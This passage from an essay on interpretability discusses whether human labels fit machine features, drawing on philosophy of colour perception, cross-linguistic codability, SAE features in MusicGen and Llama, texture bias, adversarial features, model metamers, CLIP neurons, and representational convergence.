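The third premise depends on what counts as having a concept. Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, cites estimates that people can distinguish about ten million colours and that English has eleven basic colour words. If people had only one colour concept for each basic word, the premise would be true. But people can also combine words, as in "more red than orange" or "the darker of the two". In principle, 24 yes-or-no comparisons would be enough to tell ten million colours apart, because $2^{24}$ is about 16.8 million. The philosopher Philippe Chuard objects that someone could see all these shades without having the concepts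 needed to combine words this way, such as saturation.

For labels, the combinations matter more than the outcome of this dispute. An exact shade has no everyday word, but it has a technical description. The codes that web designers use, such as #8A9A5B for a mossy green, give each of 16.8 million colours a separate name. A computer can display a colour from its code, though hardly anyone can picture it.

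### Is "that shade" a concept?

John McDowell replied to Evans that people do have a concept for every shade they see, because they can point at a sample and think "that shade". Philosophers call a concept of this kind a *demonstrative concept*. McDowell wanted experience to be conceptual because he thought only something with conceptual content could justify a belief.

On this view, having a concept of a shade takes more than pointing to a sample. McDowell required that a person be able to recognise the shade after the sample has gone, if only for a short time. Bill Brewer, who defends a similar position, also required that a person be able to use the concept when the sample is absent.

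Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, argues that this requirement defeats the reply. Kelly describes someone who can always tell two similar greens apart side by side. An examiner then shows this person one of the greens ten times and asks each time whether it was the one on the left. The person says yes five times and no five times. This person can see the difference between the greens but doesn't meet McDowell's condition for having a concept of either. Kelly thinks this is common in ordinary life. Someone choosing paint may clearly prefer one of two chips, drop both, and then be unable to tell which was which.

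One way to resist is to say that the person has a single experience of "that difference" between the chips, instead of two experiences of different shades. Kelly admits he is unsure how to answer this. Another is to drop the memory requirement. Chuard describes someone who has lost all memory of recent events but still knows what a triangle is. This person can't say whether a triangle is the same shape as one the examiner showed earlier, yet surely has the concept of a triangle. That seems right for "triangle", which the person learned long ago and can apply without remembering the test, but it is less convincing for "that shade", which has no content apart from the sample.

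Richard Heck and Joseph Levine raise a different objection. They argue that people must see a colour before they can point to it, so the pointing can't be what gives the experience its content. McDowell also changed the wording from "that shade" to "coloured thus" after Peacocke and others objected to the original phrase's use of the general concept of a shade, as Bermúdez and Cahen (2024) explain in *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*. Settegast (2023) still defends the reply in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, arguing that critics have underestimated it while acknowledging that most consider it inadequate.

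Even if McDowell is right about experience, "that shade" can't serve as a label unless the researcher attaches a sample of the colour. Without the sample, someone who reads the phrase in a list of features learns only that the feature has something to do with colour.

### Seeing a difference and remembering it

Kelly's example is a thought experiment, but there is evidence that memory really is coarser than perception. Diana Raffman used this evidence in 1995 to argue that experience contains more than people have concepts for. Some pairs of colours are easy to tell apart side by side but not when one follows the other after a short delay. Mandik reconstructs the argument for two such shades, blue₁ and blue₂:

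1. Shown separately, blue₁ and blue₂ produce different experiences.
2. To have a concept of blue₁, a person must be able to remember it when blue₂ appears.
3. People who can't tell blue₂ from blue₁ after the delay haven't remembered blue₁.
4. So they experienced blue₁ without having a concept of it.

Mandik accepts a version of the memory premise for short delays, because people tend to remember for a few seconds whatever they have conceptualised. But Mandik rejects the premise that the shades look different when people see them separately. Each might just look light blue, with "darker than" becoming part of the experience only when both are in view. This isn't far-fetched, since surroundings can make the same paint chip look grey or bright yellow. However, Mandik concedes that a further experiment, designed to control for such context effects, exposes weaknesses in the simple version of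 this reply.

People can also tell more sounds apart than they can identify. According to *Just noticeable differences*, people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but can tell many thousands apart. They are no better at telling pitches apart than other musically trained people.

Both sides in this debate can accept these facts, which affect how researchers should test labels. Suppose a feature responds to one narrow band of blue. A rater who looks at examples and then judges new pictures one at a time from memory may miss the boundary even though it is visible. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the feature responds to blue in general, or that it has no clear meaning. Keeping the examples on the screen next to each new picture would avoid this.

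Patterns that people can recognise but not describe fall into two groups. People can remember some of them, such as faces, for years. They may be able to recognise others, such as an exact shade of a colour, only while a sample is in front of them, so they can't learn the shade once and then recognise it in new pictures.

### Words for colours, sounds and smells

A pattern with no word in English may have one in another language. *Differential ineffability and the senses* (Levinson and Majid, 2014) defines *ineffability* as how hard it is to put a perception or thought into words. Majid and colleagues (2018) measured how it varies across 20 languages, including three sign languages, by asking 313 people to name 80 colours, 20 shapes, 20 sounds, 10 textures, five tastes and a set of common smells.

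Their measure, *codability*, is high when speakers of the same language give the same answer. If $N$ people describe something and $n_i$ of them use description $i$, it is

$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

$D$ is the chance that two different speakers, chosen at random, gave the same description. If ten people name a colour, and six say "red", three say "pink" and one says "rose", then $D$ is $(30 + 6 + 0)/90$, or 0.4.

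English speakers agreed well on colours, shapes and sounds, but poorly on textures, tastes and smells. The 20 languages produced 13 different rankings of the senses, although many Western thinkers have taken a ranking like the English one to be universal. In Malay, shapes were the easiest to name and smells the hardest. In Umpila, an Australian language, it was the other way round. Farsi and Lao speakers agreed completely on the tastes, while speakers of Yélî Dnye in Papua New Guinea had trouble agreeing even on colours.

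Some of the differences were associated with how people live. Estimated codability for sounds was 0.27 in communities with specialist musicians and 0.11 in those without. For smells it was 0.31 among hunter-gatherers and 0.10 elsewhere, but the sample included only one hunter-gatherer community, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Earlier work also found that the Jahai, hunter-gatherers of the Malay Peninsula, describe smells as easily as things they see.

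Smell was still hard to name in nearly all the languages, so culture may not be the whole explanation. People also mentioned pleasantness more often when describing smells than when describing what they perceived with other senses. They mostly used metaphors for sounds. English speakers describe pitch as "high" or "low", but words for big and small were more common in the sample, and some languages use words for thin and thick.

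Codability measures how much speakers agree on a description, not how precise the description is. When someone called a chip "light moss green", the researchers counted the answer as "green", so English can score well on colour even though its speakers have no common word for most shades. A low score doesn't prove that description is impossible, because "smoky" and "burnt wood" count as disagreement even though both are useful descriptions. The sounds varied only in pitch, loudness and tempo, so we can infer little from the results about timbre, which is probably harder to describe.

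The results suggest caution in claiming that a model has found something beyond language. The word lists behind CLIP-Dissect and Sparse CLIP are English, and English has few words for smell and texture. If a feature for some texture has no good match in those lists, English may lack a word that another language has, or the list may just omit the English word.

### Unnamed features in a music generator

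Music is a good place to look for unnamed concepts because it has a large technical vocabulary and many effects that listeners struggle to put into words. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) looked for such concepts in MusicGen, a music-generating model. They ran it without text prompts so that the features they found would reflect how the model organises music rather than how it responds to words.

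They passed clips from a collection of about 160,000, most of them around ten seconds long, through a large and a small version of MusicGen and trained SAEs on the activity at five layers of each. They discarded every feature that was active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the test clips. This left 4,697 features, all but 170 of them from the large version. Half came from a single SAE on an early layer. The total includes repeats because different SAEs sometimes learned nearly the same feature, as when three of them had one for distorted rock.

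Choosing examples was harder than it is for pictures. MusicGen processes sound in pieces of about 20 milliseconds, which are almost imperceptible individually, so playing someone the pieces that activate a feature most is of little use. Singh and colleagues instead averaged each feature's activity over the whole clip and took the ten clips with the highest averages. They then got labels from two sources:

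- They played the ten clips to Gemini 1.5 Flash and asked it to name and describe what the clips had in common.
- They ran the clips through classifiers from Essentia, a software library for analysing sound, which output tags for genre, mood and instruments from fixed lists.

CLAP then scored how well each label fitted the clips. The researchers also tested each source of labels with 40 listeners. For each of ten features, a listener heard three clips, chose the best of five labels and rated their confidence that it described what the clips shared. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the Essentia tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels.

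So the fixed lists did better than free description, but this doesn't show that the tags were right. The listeners had to choose one of the five labels, and they could easily be confident in a broad tag, such as a genre, even when the feature responds to something narrower. Nobody checked the labels on clips that don't activate the feature. Of the standards for a correct label, the study measured only something like coverage, as listeners perceived it.

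Many features matched established terms, such as taiko drums, hardstyle techno and baroque harpsichord. Singh and colleagues also report coherent patterns "lacking clear counterparts in theory or language", which they call uncodified. They give four examples, labelled by hand:

| Feature | What activates it |
|---|---|
| Electronic beeps and boops | Various synthetic tones and glitches |
| Single instrument, single note | One sustained note, on any of several instruments |
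| Oscillating bell-like timbres | Bell-like sounds that waver in strength |
| Romantic poppy MIDI piano | Computer-sequenced piano in pop ballads |

These examples support only half of that claim. Music theory may well have no standard term for them, but language can describe them, since the researchers did so in a few words each. Most people would understand "electronic beeps and boops". Only an expert may understand the description of the piano feature, which Singh and colleagues think responds to rigid timing and compressed dynamics (a reduced difference between loud and soft). All four are unlike faces, which people recognise but can't describe.

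MusicGen may have indescribable features, but the method is unlikely to find them. Researchers can present a feature as coherent only after hearing what its clips have in common, and they can usually put into words anything they hear that clearly. If a feature responded to something inaudible, its clips would seem unrelated. The averaging also hides brief events. A ten-second clip has about 500 pieces, and a feature that is strongly active in a few of them can have the same average as one that is weakly active throughout. If a brief sound is common in one genre, a feature for that sound could easily end up with the genre's name.

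Another of their experiments comes closer to testing recognition without words, because the listeners didn't need a label. The researchers gave ten listeners a clip that represented a feature and three new clips generated by MusicGen: one made while artificially activating the feature, one made while adding a random direction of the same strength, and one made normally. The listeners matched the right clip to the example 66 times out of 100, compared with about 33 for guessing. The researchers had selected the 50 features that were easiest to steer, so the figure doesn't apply to features in general. If listeners could match clips for a feature that none of them could describe, that would be good evidence of a recognisable pattern without words.

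People may also find words for a pattern long after they start using it. Singh and colleagues give the example of eighteenth-century galant composers, who learned a stock of standard phrases through practice. Theorists mostly named and described those phrases later. People could similarly coin words for a model's patterns, or learn the patterns from examples, as chess grandmasters learned patterns from a chess program.

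### Unknown, unannotated and unnamed

A concept can be new to the researchers who find it without being hard to describe. In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering "unknown" concepts, meaning ones that a researcher couldn't have specified in advance. For instance, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts how many people click on a headline. In practice, Peng and colleagues define a concept by a description in ordinary language, so a pattern that nobody could describe wouldn't count as one, however consistent it was.

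The same issue arises with protein models. Singh and colleagues mention two studies of ESM-2, which is trained on amino acid sequences much as a language model is trained on text. SAEs trained on its activity produced thousands of features. Many matched known biological concepts, and others appeared to be new.

A protein feature may match no annotation for several reasons. Biologists may know the pattern but not have recorded it for those proteins, just as Broden has no label for many things that people can see. The pattern may be a combination of two known ones. It may be new to biology but easy for a specialist to describe after comparing the proteins that activate the feature. Or the feature may be an accident of how the SAE divided up the model's activity. We can't tell from the number of unmatched features how often each explanation applies.

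Perception is a poor guide to what people can describe. Nobody can see or hear an amino-acid sequence as they do a face or a melody, but biologists have a rich vocabulary for proteins because they can measure them. A specialist might therefore describe an unfamiliar protein feature more precisely than most people could describe something they smell every day.

### Concepts that vary continuously

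Continuous patterns such as temperature, brightness, pitch and the tilt of a line are hard to label because labels name separate things. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that language models often represent such patterns along curves or curved surfaces, called *manifolds*, in the space of internal activity. Days of the week lie around a loop, for example, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness. When the researchers gradually moved the model's activity from the position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, its predictions also changed gradually.

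An SAE has to describe such a curve with separate features. Suppose a model represents hue as a position on a circle, so that the hue at angle $\theta$ has the coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A feature whose direction is at angle $\varphi$ and whose threshold is $b$ then has the activity

$$f(\theta) = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\theta - \varphi) - b\big).$$

If $b$ is 0.9, the feature is active for hues within about 26 degrees of $\varphi$, and it takes seven such features to cover the circle. If $b$ is 0.4, each feature is active within about 66 degrees, and three are enough. One researcher would find seven colour concepts and another three in the same model, and the borders between the concepts would come from the threshold.

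If someone labels one of the seven features "orange", the label is roughly right at the centre of the feature's range. But the feature also responds weakly to some reds or yellows, its neighbours respond to some oranges, and its activity fades smoothly, with no sharp boundary between orange and other colours. A more precise word wouldn't fix this, because the model represents the position on the circle, and no single feature contains that.

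Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant features, each active for only part of it, although an SAE could in theory represent a whole curve with a small, fixed group of features. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that depended on the last digit and were active for one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade. "Years ending in 7" could be a correct label for one of the last-digit features, but it wouldn't show that the model arranges all the years in order.

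This may partly explain why most rare features didn't match when Papadimitriou and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same embeddings. If a concept is a curve, there are many equally good ways to divide it, and two SAEs may divide it in different places. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one cause of unstable features. They also warn that someone who inspects a single piece of a curve may find no meaning in it, or imagine one that isn't there.

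One proposed method interprets features in groups. It looks for features that tend to be active together, or that consistently exclude one another, after allowing for how often each is active on its own. The method recovered known ranges such as temperature and colour. It also found a range that nobody had specified, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. That range has no standard name, but a short phrase describes it well.

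English has words for many whole ranges, such as "hue", "pitch" and "year". Where a group of features covers one of these ranges, a good label for each feature could name the range and give the feature's position in it as a number. These experiments used a language model, so they don't show that image and sound models divide ranges in the same way, but it seems likely because pictures and sounds vary continuously in many respects.

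### Describing an edge detector with a formula

Mathematics is good at describing ranges because its terms can take any value. The standard example is the *Gabor function*, which vision scientists use to describe neurons in V1 and which also fits many of the filters that image networks learn in their first layer. People usually call these edge detectors. A Gabor function gives a weight to each point $(x, y)$ around its centre:

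$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2 + \gamma^2 v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda} + \psi\right),$$

$$u = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad v = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

The cosine produces parallel stripes of positive and negative weight. The angle $\theta$ sets their tilt, $\lambda$ their width, and $\psi$ how far they are shifted from the centre. The exponential makes the stripes fade with distance, leaving a patch; $\sigma$ sets its size and $\gamma$ how elongated it is. To get the filter's response to a picture, a program multiplies the brightness at each point by the weight there and adds up the results.

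If $\psi$ is 0, the central stripe is positive and has a negative stripe on each side, so the filter responds best to a bright line. If $\psi$ is 90 degrees, the weights are positive on one side of the centre and negative on the other, so the filter responds best to an edge between light and dark. At 45 degrees, it responds best to a pattern between a line and an edge. English has no ordinary word for that pattern, but the formula describes it as well as it describes the other two.

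The formula also allows much better predictions than a label does. Someone with the formula can calculate how a filter will respond to a faint edge tilted by 20 degrees, which can't be worked out from the label "edge detector" alone. Lad and colleagues' verbal descriptions of V1 neurons often left out this kind of detail, which the formula captures with only five numbers and a position.

The formula is useful because it is short. A network's own computation exactly describes every feature in it, but for a feature in a late layer, that description can contain many millions of multiplications, and a person who read them would learn nothing about which pictures activate the feature. A feature that responds to one person's face may have no short formula, just as it has no good description in words.

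## Reading human meanings into machine features

*Anthropocentric misreading* means assuming that a machine feature matches the meaning of a human word when it doesn't. If a feature that depends on the texture of fur were labeled "dog", people would wrongly expect it to respond to a line drawing of a dog. By contrast, the label "edge detector" mostly leaves out detail.

### The argument in steps

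1. Researchers choose a label because it fits the inputs that activate a feature most strongly.
2. A reader expects the feature to behave as the word normally implies.
3. The feature can behave differently on other inputs.
4. So the label will sometimes lead the reader to expect the wrong thing.

Most labelling methods rely on the examples that activate a feature most strongly, although steering on a white image uses no examples. The strongest examples may be a poor guide to weaker ones. The contributor notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) report that CLIP's neurons sometimes behave in distinctly different ways at medium and strong activation.

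The claim about readers has less direct evidence, because the experiments below tested models, not people reading labels. It is still plausible because a one-word label is useful only if readers fill in the rest from what they know of the word. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add that researchers often favour explanations that look intuitive, which suggests to readers that the model attends to the same things they do. This point is argued rather than tested by experiment, and careful readers can resist the suggestion.

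The conclusion also depends on how the reader uses the label. For example, a wrong expectation about line drawings is harmless to someone who only sorts holiday photographs. Most of the research concerns the remaining claim, that features do not behave as their names suggest.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people for 300 milliseconds each, followed by visual noise to limit further processing, and asked them to choose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

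| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Many other answers matched neither the object nor the texture, because some of the pictures were hard for everyone. But the researchers had used only objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly when shown separately.

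Texture is enough to classify much of ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right class among its top five predictions 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues removed the useful textures by repainting the ImageNet pictures in the styles of random paintings. A network of the same kind, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, reached only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, up from 22%.

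For the cat with elephant skin, the ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. The label on that class's output neuron is about as secure as a neuron's label can be, because the network was trained to use that neuron for elephants. The label works well for ordinary photographs but fails for this image.

These networks date from 2012 to 2015, and the retraining result shows that the bias depends on the training data. The percentages therefore don't apply to current encoders such as SigLIP 2. Researchers still work on the problem in convolutional networks, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

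### Useful patterns that people can't see

People can see the texture of elephant skin, but networks can also use patterns that nobody notices. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied pictures altered so slightly that they look the same to people, though a network classifies them differently. They proposed that the alteration changes a real pattern the network had learned to use.

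Suppose there are two classes, with $y = 1$ for one and $y = -1$ for the other, and let $f(x)$ be a feature's value for picture $x$, scaled to average zero. The feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as $y$, and *robustly useful* if this remains true after the worst small change $\delta$ that someone could make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

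Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. How furry an animal looks is hard to reverse with a tiny change. A faint pixel pattern may be just as useful but easy to reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature *non-robust*.

To test whether these patterns are real, they took each training picture, picked a class at random and altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the picture as that class. To a person, the collection looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

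The new network was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. Accuracy was still 43.7% in a harder version, where all the pictures of one class got the same wrong label, so that the features people could see were consistently paired with the wrong class. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the harder one, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The network could learn from pictures of dogs marked "cat" because the hidden pattern in them also occurs in real photographs of cats.

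Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to a model while the model relies on such patterns. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because it shows that hidden patterns are enough to classify many pictures, but not how much any particular feature of a normally trained model depends on them. People may also be able to describe some of these patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with patterns people do recognise, and may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people guessed the computer's label well above chance for most of the adversarial pictures they saw.

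The explanation is also less settled and less general than its title suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes it, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial pictures that use non-robust features from those that exploit blind spots of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. Labelling is a problem even if only some useful patterns are invisible to people, because a person who names a feature by looking at its top pictures will name whatever is visible in them.

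### Noise with the same activity as a photograph

Two different mixtures of light can look exactly the same colour to a person. Vision scientists call such pairs *metamers*. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for models of vision and hearing:

1. Run a natural picture or sound through a model and record the activity at one stage.
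2. Start with random noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same activity at that stage. All later stages then match too, because they depend only on this one.
3. Ask people what the adjusted noise shows or says.

The researchers tested ten image classifiers and two speech models. About 20 people took part in each experiment, choosing from 16 categories for images or 793 words for speech. People could usually still recognise the original from metamers made from early stages. For the latest stages of the image models, they did little better than chance, although the models classified the metamers just as they had the originals. Many late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise.

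Any feature computed from a late stage, whether a neuron or an SAE direction, therefore has nearly the same activity for the noise as for the photograph. If its label is "dog", the label is wrong about the noise, and no collection of natural photographs could reveal the error.

Texture bias doesn't explain the result, since networks trained on repainted pictures had metamers that were just as hard to recognise. Training on class names doesn't explain it either, because self-supervised models, which learn without them, gave similar results. Training on pictures altered to fool the network made the metamers easier to recognise, though people still recognised them less well than natural pictures. Training on pictures with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect.

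Other models often failed to recognise a metamer too, and their accuracy was a good predictor of people's accuracy. Much of the mismatch therefore seems specific to each model, which is a reason not to copy a label from one model to a similar-looking feature in another.

Metamers don't occur in nature, so the label "dog" may be adequate for ordinary photographs. The result is more worrying when someone has a reason to construct unusual inputs.

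### The word and the thing

A single feature in CLIP can respond to both a thing and its written name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man. OpenAI compares it to a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her name. Another CLIP neuron, for finance, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". OpenAI's researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron.

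The feature resembles the human neuron only partly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a note saying "iPod" on it as an iPod, and the word "pizza" made it classify a dog as a pizza. A person would recognize the apple and read the note as a separate object. Someone who reads the label "iPod" would expect the feature to detect a device. This misreading is easy to avoid once somebody has tested the feature on written words, because the label can then be changed to "an iPod or the word 'iPod'".

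A label can also hide the associations a feature adds to the ordinary concept. OpenAI found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. Both names sound neutral, so a reader would have no reason to suspect these associations.

These examples come from one early version of CLIP, and labels have fit other multimodal neurons better. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found neurons that respond to particular image content inside language models trained only on text before being connected to an image encoder. Changing these neurons' activity could remove the matching concept from the model's captions. This is evidence about the neurons' role in the model, which is a separate standard for judging whether a label is correct.

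### "Engaged" students

The candidate labels given to a model can name something that barely affects its scores. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, June 2026) showed this with single frames from 300 webcam clips of students, whose engagement people had rated on a four-level scale. The researchers used CLIP to match each frame to one of four phrases, from "not engaged at all" to "highly engaged", and repeated the test with two other sets of phrases.

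CLIP's agreement with the human ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between −0.04 and 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. None of the other four models tested did much better, and the highest kappa was 0.10. The correct phrase didn't have the highest typical score for any level of engagement, whichever set of phrases was used. On the same frames, "engaged" usually scored highest with one set and "barely engaged" with another.

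The scores for the four phrases lay within about 0.07 of one another. Goyal and colleagues take this to mean that CLIP hardly distinguishes the levels. But at CLIP's usual temperature, even a lead of 0.03 becomes near certainty, so a program could report with high confidence that a student is engaged when the result depends mostly on the wording of the options.

When Goyal and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings of the frames, the points grouped by student and visual appearance, with all four levels of engagement mixed within each group. The plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so it could hide a smaller pattern. They didn't train a classifier to look for engagement in the embeddings, and they accept that the information may be there but entangled with identity. A single frame may also show too little to judge engagement, since even models trained for this task on whole clips reach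 only about 60% accuracy. The study shows that CLIP's score for "engaged" didn't measure engagement in these frames, but CLIP could still represent it.

CLIP did much better on 1,168 pictures of whole classrooms, with a kappa of 0.60 for the best set of phrases, although the worst set gave only 0.10. The researchers had set the "engagement" level of each picture by scoring the students' visible actions, with 3 for a raised hand, 2 for reading or writing and 0 for using a phone, and averaging the scores. CLIP probably did well by recognising these actions. A head teacher who reads "highly engaged" may think the students were interested in the lesson, but the score is evidence only of actions such as raising a hand.

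### Do networks learn human concepts unprompted?

Freiesleben and König think much research on explaining AI assumes, without good reason, that a network trained only to classify pictures will end up with the concepts people use. Researchers would then only have to find which neuron stands for which concept. They give several reasons for doubt. Some training methods deliberately spread information over many neurons. Removing a neuron that seems to represent a concept often changes little, as with the "airplane" units. People also share concepts partly because they need to communicate and handle many kinds of task, whereas a classifier has one task and can often solve it with a shortcut.

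The shortcut argument fits the texture results well. The argument about communication is weaker for CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote for other people, and modern multimodal language models also have to handle a huge variety of tasks. Such models are more likely to learn concepts like ours than the classifiers of the 2010s were. But captions contain only the distinctions that people bother to write down, so we still need to test whether these models share a given concept with us. The next section discusses one response, which is to coin new words for machine concepts instead of borrowing familiar ones.

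### Two opposite errors

Anthropocentric misreading means crediting a model with a human concept that it lacks. The opposite error is to deny a model an ability it has because the model works in an unfamiliar way. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call unjustified credit *anthropomorphic bias* and unjustified denial *anthropocentric bias*. Their terms can cause confusion here, because anthropocentric misreading is a form of what they call anthropomorphic bias.

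Their article on language models describes two forms of unjustified denial. In *auxiliary oversight*, someone takes a failed test as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something else caused the failure. For example, a model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, yet give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". Answering questions about grammar is an extra demand that has little to do with sensitivity to grammar.

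CLIP provides a similar case with pictures. OpenAI's researchers noticed that it could often identify photographs from San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. They searched for a "San Francisco" neuron and didn't find one, and the ability didn't break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city" either. Someone with only a list of labelled neurons could easily have concluded that CLIP doesn't recognise San Francisco.

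*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a system can't be truly competent if its method differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds numbers correctly with an algorithm people don't use. The model can still add, because its algorithm works for new numbers, unlike a table of memorised sums. Millière and Rathkopf propose judging competence by how general and flexible the method is.

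Recognising elephants by the texture of their skin is a narrower ability than recognising them by shape, though it isn't a lesser one just because people go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had the right class among its five best guesses for only 16.4% of the repainted pictures. When trained on the repainted pictures, it did so for 82.6% of the ordinary ones.

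More recent work also warns against both errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects unjustified denial to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called *anthropodenial*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues against unjustified credit on the grounds that systems with very different internal organisation can produce the same outputs. Looking inside the model helps with both errors, but Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to what the model does.

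### Do models converge on the structure of the world?

If the world divides into dogs, cars and trees, any system that models it well might arrive at the same divisions. Familiar words would then suit machine features because both follow the same structure. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known argument of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They report that as image models and language models get larger, the two kinds become more alike in which things they place close together and which they place far apart. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

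That hypothesis alone doesn't justify trusting labels. Human concepts would also have to follow the same structure, and according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues offer similarity to brains only as additional support. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about what the representations would be converging to. Agreement between two models doesn't settle what either one represents, a difficulty that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls the *disjunction problem*. For example, two models could group the same photographs together while both represent "an elephant or anything with elephant skin".

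The main evidence for convergence comes from comparing neighbours. Take $n$ pictures with captions. For pair $i$, find the $k$ most similar pictures according to an image model and the $k$ most similar captions according to a language model, and count how many of the pairs on the two lists are the same:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

The average over all pairs is 1 if every pair has the same neighbours in both models, and about $k/n$ if the models are unrelated. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, with $k = 10$.

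### Agreement in a small collection

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more pictures. In a small collection, two models may match an item to the same neighbour simply because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, their matches might differ but both be reasonable. For example, an image model might pair a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model pairs its caption with one about the same make of car.

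With 1,024 pairs, DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama scored 0.135 for ten neighbours and 0.058 for one. With 15 million pairs, the scores fell to 0.008 and 0.001, which is still far above chance. In the larger collections, two image models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Scores fell in a similar way in a smaller test with sound and text.

Agreement between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the total. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

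Brief captions could have caused the disagreement, so the study also tested captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet. Agreement improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words and then levelled off. Another measure compares how two models rank all pairs of pictures by distance. On this measure, an image model and a language model reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two image models, but 77 to 85% within single classes. This complicates the conclusion a little, because the two kinds of model share a good deal of the detail within a category.

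### The "Aristotelian" revision

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different weakness in the evidence, which is that some similarity scores rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. Longer vectors produce more accidental similarity, and more layers give researchers more chances to find a pair that happens to match.

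To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and calculated the score many times. Let $\tau$ be a score that the shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected version of a score $s$ is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

For example, if $s$ is 0.40 and $\tau$ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20. When researchers report the best match among many pairs of layers, the shuffled data must go through the same search.

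After this correction, measures of overall layout no longer showed image and language models becoming more alike as they improved. The correlation between one such measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models become more alike in which things they place near one another, but not in how far apart they place them.

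Gröger and colleagues report local agreement, while Koepke and colleagues, who find only coarse agreement, argue that both groups are describing the same broad overlap. Their own results support this. Gröger and colleagues looked at ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, which is about 1% of the collection. The same share of a collection of 15 million would be 150,000 pictures.

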